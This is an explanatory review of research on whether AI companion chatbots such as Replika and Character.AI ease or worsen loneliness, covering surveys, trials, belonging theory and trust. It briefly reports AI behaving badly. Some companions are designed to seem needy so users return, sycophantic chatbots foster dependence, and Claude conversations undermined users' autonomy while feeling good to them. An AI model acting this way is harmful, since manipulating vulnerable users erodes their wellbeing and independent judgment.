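The study's before-and-after figures suggest that Replika users' lonely language barely changed while it fell in every comparison group, so the relative increase doesn't necessarily mean that Replika users became lonelier. The matching may have contributed to the fall in the other groups. To find people whose posts were as lonely as those of future Replika users, the researchers had to pick unusually lonely members of those groups. Some of them were probably going through a bad period and would have recovered anyway. The result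 for suicidal language is more worrying, because such language appears to have risen among Replika users while falling among the others.

Where people posted could also have affected the results. The researchers collected each person's whole posting history, so only the second year contains posts in Replika communities, where people often say loneliness led them to the app. Someone who writes this has not necessarily become lonelier. The researchers also found these users through posts from January 2023 onwards. Replika removed erotic role play shortly after that date, so some of the distress may come from that loss rather than ordinary use.

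The biggest difficulty is that people don't start using a companion at random times. Many of Yuan's interviewees started when they were lonely or had no other support, and one had lost a partner. Neither difference-in-differences nor matching on the previous year's posts can remove the effect of a bereavement just before someone downloads the app, because the comparison users were not bereaved at the same time.

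Companion users are therefore probably lonelier partly because loneliness leads people to chatbots, and Folk and Dunn's surveys directly support this reverse causation. But it can't explain why people became less lonely when Zhao and colleagues took their AI assistants away, or why people became lonelier in a 28-day French trial that assigned them to have personal conversations with chatbots while a comparison group carried on as usual. Chatbots also seem to cause a little loneliness on average. How much each effect contributes over years of companionship is unknown, because no experiment has randomly assigned people to keep or give up a companion for that long.

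The balance matters to anyone deciding whether to cut down. If the nurse's chats have replaced evenings with friends, stopping could bring those evenings back. If her friends are unavailable because of the new rota, stopping would take away some comfort without giving her any company. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone gives time to a chatbot instead of a friend, the friend also loses company and support, a loss that surveys of chatbot users alone can't measure.

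## Who gains from a chatbot's support, and who does worse?

The small average effects in trials and year-long surveys could result from larger, opposing effects that partly cancel out. A chatbot might help isolated people and harm sociable ones, or the reverse. Hu's study of Chinese students, like other work in this area, draws on two competing predictions from earlier research on online communication.

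According to the compensation hypothesis, people with few social ties gain most, because the chatbot supplies something they lack. A widower with nobody to talk to gets a conversation he would not otherwise have had, while a woman with five close friends gets one more source of sympathy. According to the enhancement hypothesis, people with good social ties gain most, because they can use what they get from the chatbot in their other relationships. The woman might work out with a chatbot why she is annoyed with a friend and then call the friend, but the widower has nobody to call.

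The compensation hypothesis is that people with few social ties turn to chatbots more and benefit more when they do. The evidence is much stronger for the first claim than for the second.

### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for over a month. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. Participants answered six questions about well-being and reported how many friends and relatives they could talk to about private matters. Some also donated their chats. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* reports 244 donors, while the preprint analyses almost 465,000 messages from 237 of them.

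How many people use Character.AI for companionship depends on how researchers measure it. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their most-used chatbot in words like "friend" or "romantic partner", and 93% of those who donated their chats had at least one conversation that resembled companionship. The 93% figure probably overstates companionship use, because someone who acts out a love story with a fictional character may just be enjoying the story.

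Companionship users had lower well-being on all three measures. Those who gave companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot scored 0.48 points lower than people who used chatbots as intensively for other reasons. The gap was 0.22 points when the researchers controlled for the number of close friends and relatives instead of intensity of use. People one standard deviation higher on the measure of close ties scored about half a point higher, so having people to confide in mattered at least as much as the reason for using a chatbot.

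### Reading an interaction effect

Zhang and colleagues also report that the link between companionship and low well-being was stronger among people who used chatbots intensively, and among people more willing to tell a chatbot personal things.

At average intensity, companionship users scored 0.40 points lower on well-being than people with other reasons for using chatbots. Among those other users, each additional standard deviation of intensity was associated with 0.30 points more well-being. For companionship users, adding the interaction of −0.31 gives 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01 points, or practically no difference. The table applies the same calculation to self-disclosure.

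| Predicted well-being (points) | One standard deviation below average | Average | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By intensity of use** | | | |
| Other users | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Companionship users | −0.39 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Gap | −0.09 | −0.40 | −0.71 |
| **By self-disclosure** | | | |
| Other users | −0.08 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Companionship users | +0.02 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
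| Gap | +0.10 | −0.28 | −0.66 |

*Zero is the score of an otherwise similar person who uses chatbots for another reason, at average intensity or disclosure.*

Both gaps widen from left to right, but for different reasons. Companionship users who used chatbots heavily were no worse off than those who used them lightly, but among everyone else, heavy use went with higher well-being. That advantage may partly reflect enthusiasm, since the intensity scale includes questions about how emotionally connected people feel to their chatbots. The disclosure gap is more worrying because the companionship users most willing to confide had lower well-being scores than those who held back.

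The evidence for both interactions is not very strong. Both depend on the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot. When the researchers instead grouped people by how they described their chatbots, which put half the sample in the companionship group, neither interaction was statistically significant.

People who already felt worse may have confided more, and the donated chats suggest this could also explain the result on disclosure. Of the conversations in which people revealed the most, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. One user remembered being called "bad" by foster parents and anxiously asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". A person in that position would probably report low well-being with or without a chatbot. As the researchers acknowledge, a survey at a single moment can't show whether confiding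 made people feel worse or the reverse. Stanford's summary nevertheless states that users with few offline ties "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots", though the study didn't observe that order.

### Do people with few ties gain more?

The Character.AI survey weakly supports the claim that people with few ties seek out chatbots. People with one standard deviation fewer close ties were about 3 percentage points more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and slightly more willing to confide in them. Non-binary participants were 18 points more likely than women to use them for companionship, perhaps because some had less support, but there were fewer than 60 non-binary participants. Single people were 5 points less likely to use them for companionship, which doesn't fit the compensation hypothesis, although single people don't necessarily lack friends.

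Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the link between companionship and well-being depended on how many close ties people had. Their data fitted a model without this interaction about 6.5 times better than a model with it. But the margin of error on the interaction, −0.14 to +0.28 points, was wide compared with the 0.22-point gap between companionship users and others, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for isolated people or for well-connected ones.

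The survey did find an interaction between close ties and overall intensity of use. Having more close ties went with higher well-being, but less so among heavy users, which Zhang and colleagues take as consistent with chatbots weakening the benefits of human relationships. The same interaction also means that heavy use went with a bigger well-being advantage among people with few ties (0.36 points per standard deviation) than among people with many (0.14 points), as the compensation hypothesis predicts. Because both patterns come from the same interaction, the statistics alone can't be used to choose between the two readings.

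Stanford's article reports that people with smaller networks who used chatbots intensely tended to have poor well-being. In the preprint's figures, these people scored below average, but well above light users with equally few ties. Their low scores therefore reflect their lack of close ties more than their heavy use.

Hu's repeated surveys of the same students support enhancement more clearly. Among students with plenty of support from family and friends at the start, those who felt one standard deviation more supported by chatbots in the second survey were 0.29 standard deviations less lonely in the third. Among students with little human support, the difference was only 0.02 and could easily be due to chance. As Hu stresses, chatbots did not make these students lonelier, but the students got no detectable benefit either.

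Students with good human support also showed a smaller rise in social anxiety when they felt supported by chatbots. Hu suggests they may use a chatbot to sort out their feelings and prepare to ask someone for help, whereas a student with nobody to ask can't take that next step. This remains a guess because the study didn't record whether students went on to ask anyone.

The result needs replicating for two other reasons. Hu tested the role of human support only between the second and third surveys. Between the first and second, feeling supported by a chatbot had not clearly predicted loneliness. The depression figures are also odd, because the share of students above the cut-off for moderate symptoms rose from 55% in the second survey to 73% in the third, while the average score hardly changed.

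### Similar use, different users

Users differ in more than their number of friends. The survey of Replika users by Ciriello and colleagues suggested that attachment style also matters. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) examined many such differences at once among 404 people who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more.

Their statistical model accounted for about half of the variation in loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), social network size and problematic chatbot use all contributed. How often people used chatbots had no significant link with loneliness. Longer sessions had no direct link with it once the model included the other factors, but they were associated with more problematic use, which was associated with more loneliness. Long sessions may therefore mean little in themselves,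 but matter more when the person has tried to stop sooner and failed.

Liu and colleagues then sorted the participants into seven profiles using K-means clustering, which groups people with similar answers. The profiles showed that people with similar patterns of use could be doing very differently. Some users had gained social confidence, while others seemed at risk of becoming more isolated.

The profiles are a good argument against giving every user the same advice, but they are weaker evidence about causes. K-means always produces as many groups as researchers request, and Liu and colleagues chose seven partly because those groups were easy to interpret. The groups average fewer than 60 people. The researchers also used loneliness to form the profiles, so finding a group of lonely, dependent users doesn't show that dependence made them lonely.

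### Teenagers and young adults

Surveys differ on how common it is for young people to use chatbots for company. *Do chatbots fill a social void?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Arthur Bran Herbener and Malene Flensborg Damholdt surveyed 1,599 students at 15 Danish high schools. Of these, 234 (14.6%) reported a friend-like conversation with a chatbot in the past month. When the researchers read what these students had talked about, they found that most of it was practical, such as schoolwork. Only 39 students, or 2.4% of all those surveyed, had used a chatbot for casual company or emotional support.

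Those 39 students were lonelier and felt less supported than students who didn't use chatbots, and also than students who used them for practical tasks. The second comparison suggests that loneliness goes with a particular kind of use, not with an interest in chatbots generally. The 39 tended to start these chats when they felt lonely, were in a bad mood or needed to confide in someone. Feeling friendship with the chatbot did not predict use, so most of them apparently used it to cope. This fits the claim that people with less support seek out chatbots, but the survey took place only once, so it can't show whether the chats helped.

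In Gallup's 2026 survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion, according to Gault, a much higher share than in the Danish study. The difference probably comes partly from newer and more familiar chatbots, and partly from the questions. Gallup relied on young people's own descriptions of their use, whereas Herbener and Damholdt checked what the conversations were about.

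As in Denmark, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. Those with online-only friends were also more likely to use it for companionship. Gallup's researchers caution that their findings can't show why. In most countries, young people usually rated their AI companionship as of medium quality, but almost half of Australian users rated it highly, compared with 12% in Poland, so attitudes seem to vary widely between countries.

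About 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the remaining 7% were all among the 33% who used AI as a companion, 26 of every 33 companion users, or 79%, would still have a strong friendship. These users may nevertheless be very reluctant to tell a friend about a particular problem.

Gallup also looked at young people who had none of the kinds of friendship in the survey. They stood out most for having no trusted adult outside the family, even after the researchers accounted for country, age, gender and how well the young people got on with their parents. A survey that counts only friends of the same age could miss this group's most important need.

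### Students who credited Replika with helping them

The most striking favourable evidence comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika when it ran on GPT-3, a model several generations behind current ones. The students were lonelier than typical students but still perceived high social support. Many used Replika as a friend, a therapist and an intellectual mirror at the same time. About 3%, or roughly 30 people, reported that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts.

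These reports deserve to be taken seriously. A benefit to 3% of users could easily go undetected in an average across all users, and preventing even one suicide would outweigh making many people slightly lonelier. The reports also fit the experiments in which people felt better soon after confiding in a chatbot. Someone in acute distress at night may need that short-term relief.

But the survey had no control group. Suicidal thoughts often come and go, so some of the students might have recovered that night without Replika, and could sincerely have credited it because they were using it at the time. People whom Replika had failed to help, or had made worse, were also more likely to have deleted it and less likely to take part. The survey shows that some people believed the app had helped them through a crisis, but not how many it helped or harmed overall.

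Other evidence suggests that relying on a chatbot in a crisis would be dangerous. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, discusses these reports alongside a test in which none of 29 commercially available chatbots gave an adequate crisis response. It suggests that chatbots may help mostly indirectly, by easing loneliness and helping people manage their emotions. That would reconcile the reports with the test, because a companion chatbot could ease someone's distress and still fail to recognise an emergency.

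### Isolated people and people who find contact hard

If chatbots can compensate anyone for a lack of human contact, they should help people who have little and can't easily get more. *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, an interview-style survey that predates today's models, describes Replika users in such circumstances. Of 59 users, 14 had started chatting to combat loneliness, often because they could rarely see people or were very anxious around them. One man had been "alone in a hospital". Four others had a health problem that limited their mobility and left them with little company.

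These accounts explain why people tried Replika, but they don't measure whether it made them less lonely. Hu cites interviews in which older people found that a chatbot eased loneliness by making them feel that somebody was present in the conversation. The pooled trials with older adults were too small and varied to show whether such feelings reduce loneliness in general. Hu also cites research that treats chatbots as an accessible source of company for autistic people, who may find it easier to talk without having to read faces or reply at once.

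For people with social anxiety, the same ease could be a drawback if it lets them avoid the situations they fear. Anxiety rose among Hu's students who felt supported by chatbots. That is a reason to check whether an anxious user is seeing more people or fewer, though it doesn't prove that chatbots help people avoid those situations.

The evidence for compensation is therefore weakest for the people who might benefit most. The large surveys and trials consist mainly of students and people who do paid tasks online, while the studies of housebound, very old or autistic users are mostly small or rely on interviews. A chatbot may well help these groups more than it helps the average student, but no large controlled trial has shown this.

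### Who could realistically turn to a person?

Whether a chatbot is a good choice for someone depends on what they would do without it. Most young people could realistically turn to a person instead. Students live and study among people their own age, and in the Canadian trial, texting a randomly chosen classmate reduced loneliness while texting a chatbot did not. At least 79% of Gallup's young companion users already had a strong in-person friendship. For them, a chatbot is a good choice only if it helps at least as much as talking to a person would.

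Many working adults also have people to turn to, even if they have got out of the habit of doing so. When Zhao and colleagues asked ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks, about 42% of those who described their social lives reported an improvement, and 9% said their social lives were worse or mixed. People who were more satisfied with their social contact after the first week tended to be less lonely at the end. Satisfaction accounted for about twice as much of the reduction in loneliness as time spent socialising, though this analysis was exploratory. These participants used AI mostly for work and information, so the result may not apply to people who depend on a companion chatbot.

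Other people could have company if somebody provided it. A youth worker or sports coach could become the trusted adult a teenager lacks, but deleting an app won't provide one. In YouthLink Scotland's *Generation Isolation 2025* (2025), 39% of young people had turned to chatbots for advice, company or support. Young people said that affordable activities and safe, enjoyable places to meet would most improve their lives outside school. A chatbot might be better than nothing for a teenager in a town without such a place, but a council deciding how to spend its money should compare the chatbot with opening one.

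For someone who is housebound or in hospital, a chatbot's value depends on whether other people are available at the time. Replacing a daughter's Sunday visit or a volunteer's Wednesday phone call with a chatbot would probably be a loss. At three in the morning, when the realistic alternative is the radio or lying awake, a chatbot may be better than either.

People with severe social anxiety may feel unable to approach even people who are close by. Telling them to ring a friend ignores this difficulty, but comparing a chatbot only with being alone sets too low a standard. Liu and colleagues list cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits, among the effective treatments for loneliness. A useful trial would compare a chatbot with this therapy and with a waiting list, then check months later whether participants had more contact with other people.

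## Can a chatbot give belonging, practical help and someone to care for?

A housebound person may need somebody to talk to, a lift to the clinic and a reason to feel useful. Ratings of how people feel after a conversation don't cover the last two needs. Smith and colleagues make a broader comparison, using fifty years of research to identify what close relationships do for people and then asking how much of this a chatbot can do.

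### Chatbots and close relationships, function by function

Smith and colleagues define a close relationship as one in which two partners influence each other strongly, in many kinds of activity, often and over a long period. Chatbots easily provide frequent contact. In one survey, 19 Replika users talked to the chatbot for an average of two to three hours a day. A variety of shared activities is harder to provide, because a user can talk to a chatbot about cooking or raising children but can't do either with it.

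Influence between a user and a chatbot is mostly one-way. Some Replika users changed their habits on the chatbot's advice, but a user can change only what the chatbot says, because it has no job, health or plans to affect. Smith and colleagues consider this the greatest difference between chatbot and human relationships.

The table shows their comparison of what each kind of relationship provides. The last column adds how far newer systems have reduced the limits.

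| Function | What a chatbot can offer | Main limits | Have newer systems reduced them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Replies that make people feel understood | Poor memory, out-of-place replies, no sense of being chosen | Memory has improved, but being chosen is no closer |
| Emotional support | Comfort at any hour | No touch or physical presence | Partly, through voice and video calls |
| Informational support | Advice on almost any subject | Some of it is false | Partly, through web search, but errors remain |
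| Tangible support | Almost nothing | No body | Only for errands that can be done online |
| Personal growth | A safe place to try out interests and identities | Novelty fades and the chatbot mirrors the user | Unclear |

Memory has changed most since Smith and colleagues published their analysis in July 2025. They describe Replika users on Reddit who complained that they had to repeat themselves and even remind the app of their names. Replika's newer memory system should reduce this problem. Better memory may still not make chatbots much more like human companions, since it made little difference to attachment or social health in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

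The row on personal growth draws on self-expansion theory, which holds that people want to gain new abilities and perspectives and that close relationships help them do so. Partners take on some of each other's interests, as when someone marries a birdwatcher and starts to notice birds. An accepting partner also makes it safer to try new things. Chatbots seem better at providing acceptance than at passing on interests. In about 11% of 227 online discussions about Replika, at least one person mentioned using it to explore relationships outside heterosexual norms, which some people might hesitate to do with another person.

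Chatbots are worse at offering anything new. Developers often design companions to match the user. AutoPal, for example, becomes more extroverted when the user claims to be an extrovert. Such a chatbot is comfortable to talk to but unlikely to introduce the user to new interests. In a two-week study of new Replika users, sessions shrank from about 20 minutes on the first day to about 10 from the third day onwards. These participants had not sought out a companion, so they may have lost interest sooner than people who had. But some committed users also report that the replies came to feel scripted.

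### The everyday support users describe

In *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts*, Ta, Griffith and colleagues (2020) studied which kinds of support people mention when not asked about support directly. They collected 4,434 reviews of Replika from Google's app store and analysed the 1,854 that mentioned any kind of support. They also asked 66 users what they liked about Replika and whether it had affected them.

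One list of five kinds of support adds companionship and appraisal to the usual three, which are emotional, informational and tangible support. Companionship support is company that strengthens a person's sense of belonging, and appraisal support is feedback that helps people judge their own abilities and worth.

| Kind of support | Share of the 1,854 reviews that mentioned support | Share of all 4,434 reviews | Share of the 66 survey participants |
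|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | 77% | 32% | 65% |
| Emotional | 45% | 19% | 48% |
| Informational | 16% | 7% | 9% |
| Appraisal | 9% | 4% | 20% |
| Tangible | None | None | None |

The 77% figure covers only reviews that the researchers had picked because they mentioned support. Among all reviews, about a third mentioned companionship. In the survey, 35% of users said that Replika had not affected them or that they were unsure. The data also date from 2018 and 2019, when some users complained of repetitive or nonsensical messages, so the shares could be quite different for current products. The lack of tangible support is less likely to have changed.

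Companionship support is the closest of the five to belonging, but the comments that Ta and colleagues quote mostly describe having company. One reviewer recommended Replika to fill the gap "when you're feeling lonely and all your friends are busy". Comments about appraisal support suggest a more lasting benefit. Some users practised social skills with Replika, and one wrote, "I'm slowly learning to open up to people now."

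### Practical help and touch

Health researchers often ask about practical help when they measure support. In *Relationship between social support status and mortality in a community-based population* (Uzuki, Konta and colleagues, 2020), 16,651 people who attended health check-ups in Japan answered five questions about their support. Three of the questions were about whether they had someone to consult when they were in trouble, someone to consult when they felt physically unwell, and someone to help them with daily tasks. A devoted chatbot user might honestly answer yes to the first two with the chatbot in mind, but not to the third.

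A chatbot with access to a person's accounts can order soup or book a taxi, although the user pays and somebody else does the physical work. A friend who brings soup also sees that the flat is cold and that the sick person hasn't got out of bed since yesterday. People who help in person often learn things that a sick person wouldn't think to type to a chatbot.

Smith and colleagues say physical presence also makes comforting words more effective. A friend can hear that someone's voice is unsteady and take their hand. Voice and video calls could give a chatbot some of those cues. The researchers think developers may soon combine chatbots with robots that offer touch, but they still consider chatbots far from matching a person's physical presence. The gap matters most to people who are ill, frail or looking after small children, because they need help that words can't provide.

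### What belonging requires

People can have plenty of company without feeling that they belong. Baumeister and Leary (1995), in *The Need to Belong*, proposed that everyone needs at least a few lasting relationships with frequent, mostly conflict-free contact, in which they believe the other person cares about their welfare and will continue to do so. Chatting every morning with an indifferent barista would not fully satisfy this need, and neither would having a loving brother who works abroad and rarely calls.

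Counting conversations is a poor way to measure belonging. Leary and Gabriel (2022) note in *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging* that most earlier writers had treated human sociability as mere interaction and living in groups.

A chatbot easily provides frequent, pleasant contact. Whether it can provide lasting concern depends on whether the concern has to be real. Baumeister and Leary thought the concern would ideally be mutual, but that mutuality might be "merely desirable rather than essential". In their view, people's perception that someone has lasting concern for them may matter most. If so, a user who sincerely believes that her chatbot cares about her could satisfy her need to belong, even if she is wrong.

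De Freitas similarly argues in Stanford Social Innovation Review that companions "can provide benefits characteristic of social bonds". But the experiments behind this claim measured momentary relief from loneliness. According to Baumeister and Leary, pleasant conversations with strangers don't satisfy the need to belong and appeal mainly as possible first steps towards a lasting relationship. Feeling better after 15 minutes with a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of belonging.

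Many committed users also lack the belief that the theory requires. Like many of the users Manoli and colleagues studied, they don't think the chatbot is sentient, and it is hard to be confident that something without feelings will keep caring about them. Users can't count on the relationship continuing either. Friends move away and die too, but a relationship with a chatbot can also end because a company runs out of money. After the companion app Soulmate closed, former users compared the loss to a death, and Character.AI's future depends on a bankruptcy sale.

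Baumeister and Leary's theory also predicts that people who already have enough close relationships should be less eager to form new ones. If chatbots satisfied the need to belong, their users should therefore want less human company. One Replika user whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed no longer saw the need for friends. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, however, newcomers to Replika reported a stronger wish for company than people who played word games, at least for the first two weeks. Replika evidently hadn't satisfied the average newcomer's need to belong. For an isolated person, a chatbot that did satisfy this need could also have a drawback, because the person would have one less reason to look for human company.

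Belonging can also come from a group. Baumeister and Leary imagine a young man with no family or close relationships who is content because he is heavily involved in a radical political movement. A chatbot talks to one user and has no group for that user to join. Replika users may find some of this belonging in the online communities where they meet, but it comes from the other users.

### Two recent studies of belonging and relatedness

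ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem*, directly claims that chatbots provide belonging. It describes *AI companions and loneliness*, a paper in *Psychology & Marketing* by Varqa Shamsi Bahar of Durham University and colleagues, who conducted one qualitative and four quantitative studies with 1,447 people in Britain and the United States. The paper introduces the term "synthetic mindfulness" for a user's perception that a companion is attentive, non-judgmental and responsive.

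Users who perceived their companion this way felt more accepted, valued and connected, which the researchers count as belonging, and more worthy of attention, which they count as self-esteem. Both feelings went with less loneliness. According to the headline, companions reduce loneliness, but the text also uses the weaker phrase "associated with" to link these feelings to lower loneliness. Someone who already feels accepted by friends may be less lonely for that reason and also more inclined to see a chatbot as attentive.

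Bahar recommends companion chatbots as temporary help for loneliness caused by particular circumstances, such as moving to a new place. This advice is sensible, but it suggests that the studies measured something narrower than Baumeister and Leary's idea of belonging, which requires a bond that the person expects to last. A chatbot could make someone feel accepted during a difficult few months without providing such a bond.

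*Self-Expansion Through AI* examines relatedness and loneliness separately. Ali Sahandi and Jaime Banks reanalysed a survey of 467 adults in Britain and the United States who used text-based AI for social purposes. About three-quarters named a general assistant such as ChatGPT as their companion. The researchers used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people who gave similar answers. They based the groups on five measures, including how useful people found the AI, how in tune with it they felt and whether they thought it could have feelings. The table lists the five groups from least to most bonded, with average scores from 1 to 7.

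| Profile | Share of users | Belief that the AI can have feelings | Relatedness | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.13 | 2.67 | 4.05 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 1.69 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.43 | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 3.36 | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 3.94 | 6.00 | 2.63 |

Relatedness rises steadily down the table, and differences between the profiles account for 34% of its variation. They account for only 4% of the variation in loneliness, which rises and falls from one profile to the next. Sahandi and Banks conclude that AI can satisfy immediate relational needs but may not resolve a wider disconnection from people.

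The strong result for relatedness is less surprising because the measures overlap. Participants rated how much interacting with the AI affected their feelings of closeness and care, and the profiles depended partly on how close and connected they felt to the AI. Someone who reports a bond with a chatbot will almost certainly report that talking to it makes them feel close. The loneliness questions are a better test of whether the bond made a wider difference, because they covered the person's life in general over the past two weeks.

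On those questions, the most bonded users were the least lonely group, which seems to contradict studies in which people close to their chatbots were lonelier. But this group had only about 30 members, and it differed clearly from only two of the other four groups. A single survey also can't show whether the bond eased their loneliness or whether people with good social lives found it easier to enjoy a chatbot. Time spent chatting had no clear link with either outcome.

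Baumeister and Leary argue that belonging requires perceiving that the other person cares about you. Yet even the most bonded users averaged just below the midpoint on whether the AI could have feelings. They reported a great deal of closeness and care without being convinced that the AI could care about them. Either people need less belief in the other's concern than the theory suggests, or these users felt close to the AI without fully belonging. The loneliness scores can't show which explanation is right.

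### Being chosen, compromise and introductions

A chatbot doesn't give users the experience of being chosen. Smith and colleagues point out that part of the thrill of a new friendship is not knowing whether the other person will like us back, and that interest from someone selective is especially rewarding. Anyone who downloads a companion chatbot is guaranteed its interest, so that interest is little evidence that they are wanted. This resembles the argument that care means more when it takes effort to give, but it concerns acceptance rather than effort.

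Friends also have to accommodate each other. Suppose the nurse wants to talk about her shift, but her friend has just separated from her husband. The nurse may spend the whole evening listening instead. With a chatbot, she would always get the conversation she wanted. Smith and colleagues argue that users miss out on the benefits of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for them. They also worry that people who get used to a companion without wishes of its own may find it harder to negotiate with people. In one study they cite, men's comments on a Replika forum often had themes of dominance and control. Such comments can't show whether the men behaved differently towards women afterwards, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet documented whether long-term use weakens social skills.

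The lack of introductions may be a bigger loss for a lonely person. People often make friends through other friends, and a chatbot has no friends to introduce. It can suggest a choir or help someone write a message to an old classmate. One 42-year-old woman in Ta and colleagues' survey said Replika had encouraged her to find feasible ways of socialising. But a friend can also go along to the choir and tell the others that the newcomer is good company. Someone who would struggle to go alone may need that help.

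### The benefits of helping someone

People also benefit from giving support. *Providing social support may be more beneficial than receiving it* (Brown, Nesse and colleagues, 2003) followed older married adults for five years. Those who gave practical help to friends, relatives or neighbours, or emotional support to their husband or wife, were less likely to die during that time. Receiving support made no difference to the risk of dying once the researchers took giving into account. The University of Michigan's *People who give, live longer* reports that the risk was over twice as high among people who helped nobody as among those who gave at least some help. Such help was common, as roughly three-quarters of participants had helped a friend, relative or neighbour without pay in the previous year.

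The researchers observed who helped others rather than assigning people to help. Healthy people can do more for others and also tend to live longer, which could make helping look more protective than it is. *Association of providing/receiving support on the mortality of older adults* reports that, among older people in Taiwan who lived with their families, giving family support was associated with 18% lower mortality, but only 11% lower after accounting for health. Unmeasured differences in health could explain some of the remaining 11%. It is plausible that helping others prolongs life, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

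*Well-Being and Institutional Care in Older Adults* describes several competing theories about how giving and receiving support affect well-being. Equity theory predicts that people feel distressed and guilty when they receive more support than they give. Another theory holds that people are better off the more support they receive and the less they have to give. A third predicts that supporting others raises well-being. Studies of receiving support have found good, neutral and bad effects, while the smaller number of studies on giving support tend to find more favourable ones. *We Feel Good*, a study of romantic couples, likewise notes that supporting a partner may matter more for a person's health than being supported.

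If equity theory is right, chatbots have an advantage for people who already depend heavily on others. A man with a long illness who has rung his sister three times this week may feel too guilty to ring again, but he owes a chatbot nothing. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* attributes some of the appeal of AI companions to the fact that they "never demand anything in return". But a chatbot also gives him no chance to help anybody. He could listen to his sister's worries from his bed, and she might be glad of it.

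### Can a chatbot need its user?

Some users look after their chatbots and feel needed by them. Smith and colleagues report that Replika users have described the chatbot as having desires and needs, and Xie and Pentina's interviewees tried to cheer it up when it seemed sad. Some companies encourage this by making a chatbot seem to depend on the user coming back.

Whether caring for a chatbot does people any good depends on why helping is beneficial. If the benefit comes from feeling useful, a character that convincingly appears to need comfort might provide some of it, just as a sad film can make people cry for someone who doesn't exist. A chatbot can't provide the benefit if it comes from what the help achieves, or from the gratitude and favours that follow. A neighbour who gets a lift to hospital arrives on time and may later return the favour. Brown and colleagues' finding about practical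 help therefore has no equivalent with a chatbot. Their finding about comforting a spouse is closer to what Replika users do, but none of these mortality studies involved caring for software.

People also seem less ready to care for a chatbot than for a person. Students in Li's trial showed less empathy towards the chatbot Sam than towards a peer. People who do care for a chatbot may take on the burden of a dependant without all the rewards. Smith and colleagues warn that characters that seem needy can leave users feeling obliged to attend to them constantly. A company can design a character to keep asking for comfort, whereas a friend usually needs it only until a problem such as an exam or a divorce is over. Smith and colleagues also cite a survey of 123 Replika users in which people who rated the relationship more highly showed more signs of dependence, such as withdrawal symptoms.

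An experiment could test whether feeling needed by a chatbot has any value. Researchers could randomly assign lonely people to a chatbot that asks for their advice and comfort, to the same chatbot without these requests, or to a person who asks for similar help. They could then measure how useful participants felt and how often they helped other people over the following months, because caring for a chatbot might either encourage people to help others or take up the time they would have spent doing so.

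A chatbot could also point a user who wants to help towards someone who would benefit. If a widower mentions that his neighbour has an operation on Thursday, a chatbot that remembers this could suggest on Friday that he ring her.

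## Can a chatbot be trusted as a friend is trusted?

A man who tells a friend about his debts trusts her to be caring, honest and reliable. He expects her to care what happens to him, to tell him if his repayment plan is foolish, and to go on keeping his secret. A person can meet one of these expectations and fail another. For example, a devoted brother may be too loyal to criticise, and a frank colleague may forget to ring back.

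Feeling trust is also different from having good reason to trust. Good reasons to trust a friend include her record of keeping secrets and the fact that she could lose the friendship by telling them. Questionnaires measure only the feeling. In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked people whether a chatbot had goodwill, was truthful and was dependable. Those items cover all three parts of trust, but a convincing fraudster could score highly on all of them.

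The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports a case in which people's feelings about a chatbot did not match their grounds for trusting it. The AI company Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude and found rare ones that undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. The people affected at first rated those conversations positively.

### Why a chatbot feels safe to confide in

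Someone who confides in a friend risks being judged, being gossiped about or burdening the friend with worry. A chatbot seems to remove all these risks, which is consistent with the lower fear of judgment in the experiments described earlier.

In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues found a similar appeal in a Reddit forum for Replika users. They analysed 111 randomly chosen posts from 2023 and 2024, along with 4,401 comments. Users described the app as a safe space and told it about their daily lives, mental health and sexual preferences. One user reported every detail of the day to a Replika character, which then wrote it up in its diary. Another, who seldom talked about feelings, said that talking about them with Replika had made it easier to be open elsewhere.

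Users' sense of safety is partly justified. The software doesn't judge them, meet their colleagues or worry about their troubles. But a company runs it, which users can easily forget while talking to a character.

### The company behind the conversation

When the nurse from the earlier example types into an app that she feels ashamed, the company may keep a copy, whereas a friend would not write it down. According to Henriksen and colleagues, Luka, the company behind Replika, tells users in its privacy policy not to share sensitive information that they don't want the company to use. This advice is odd because Luka markets Replika as a confidant. The Mozilla Foundation has also criticised how Luka collects, uses and protects such information.

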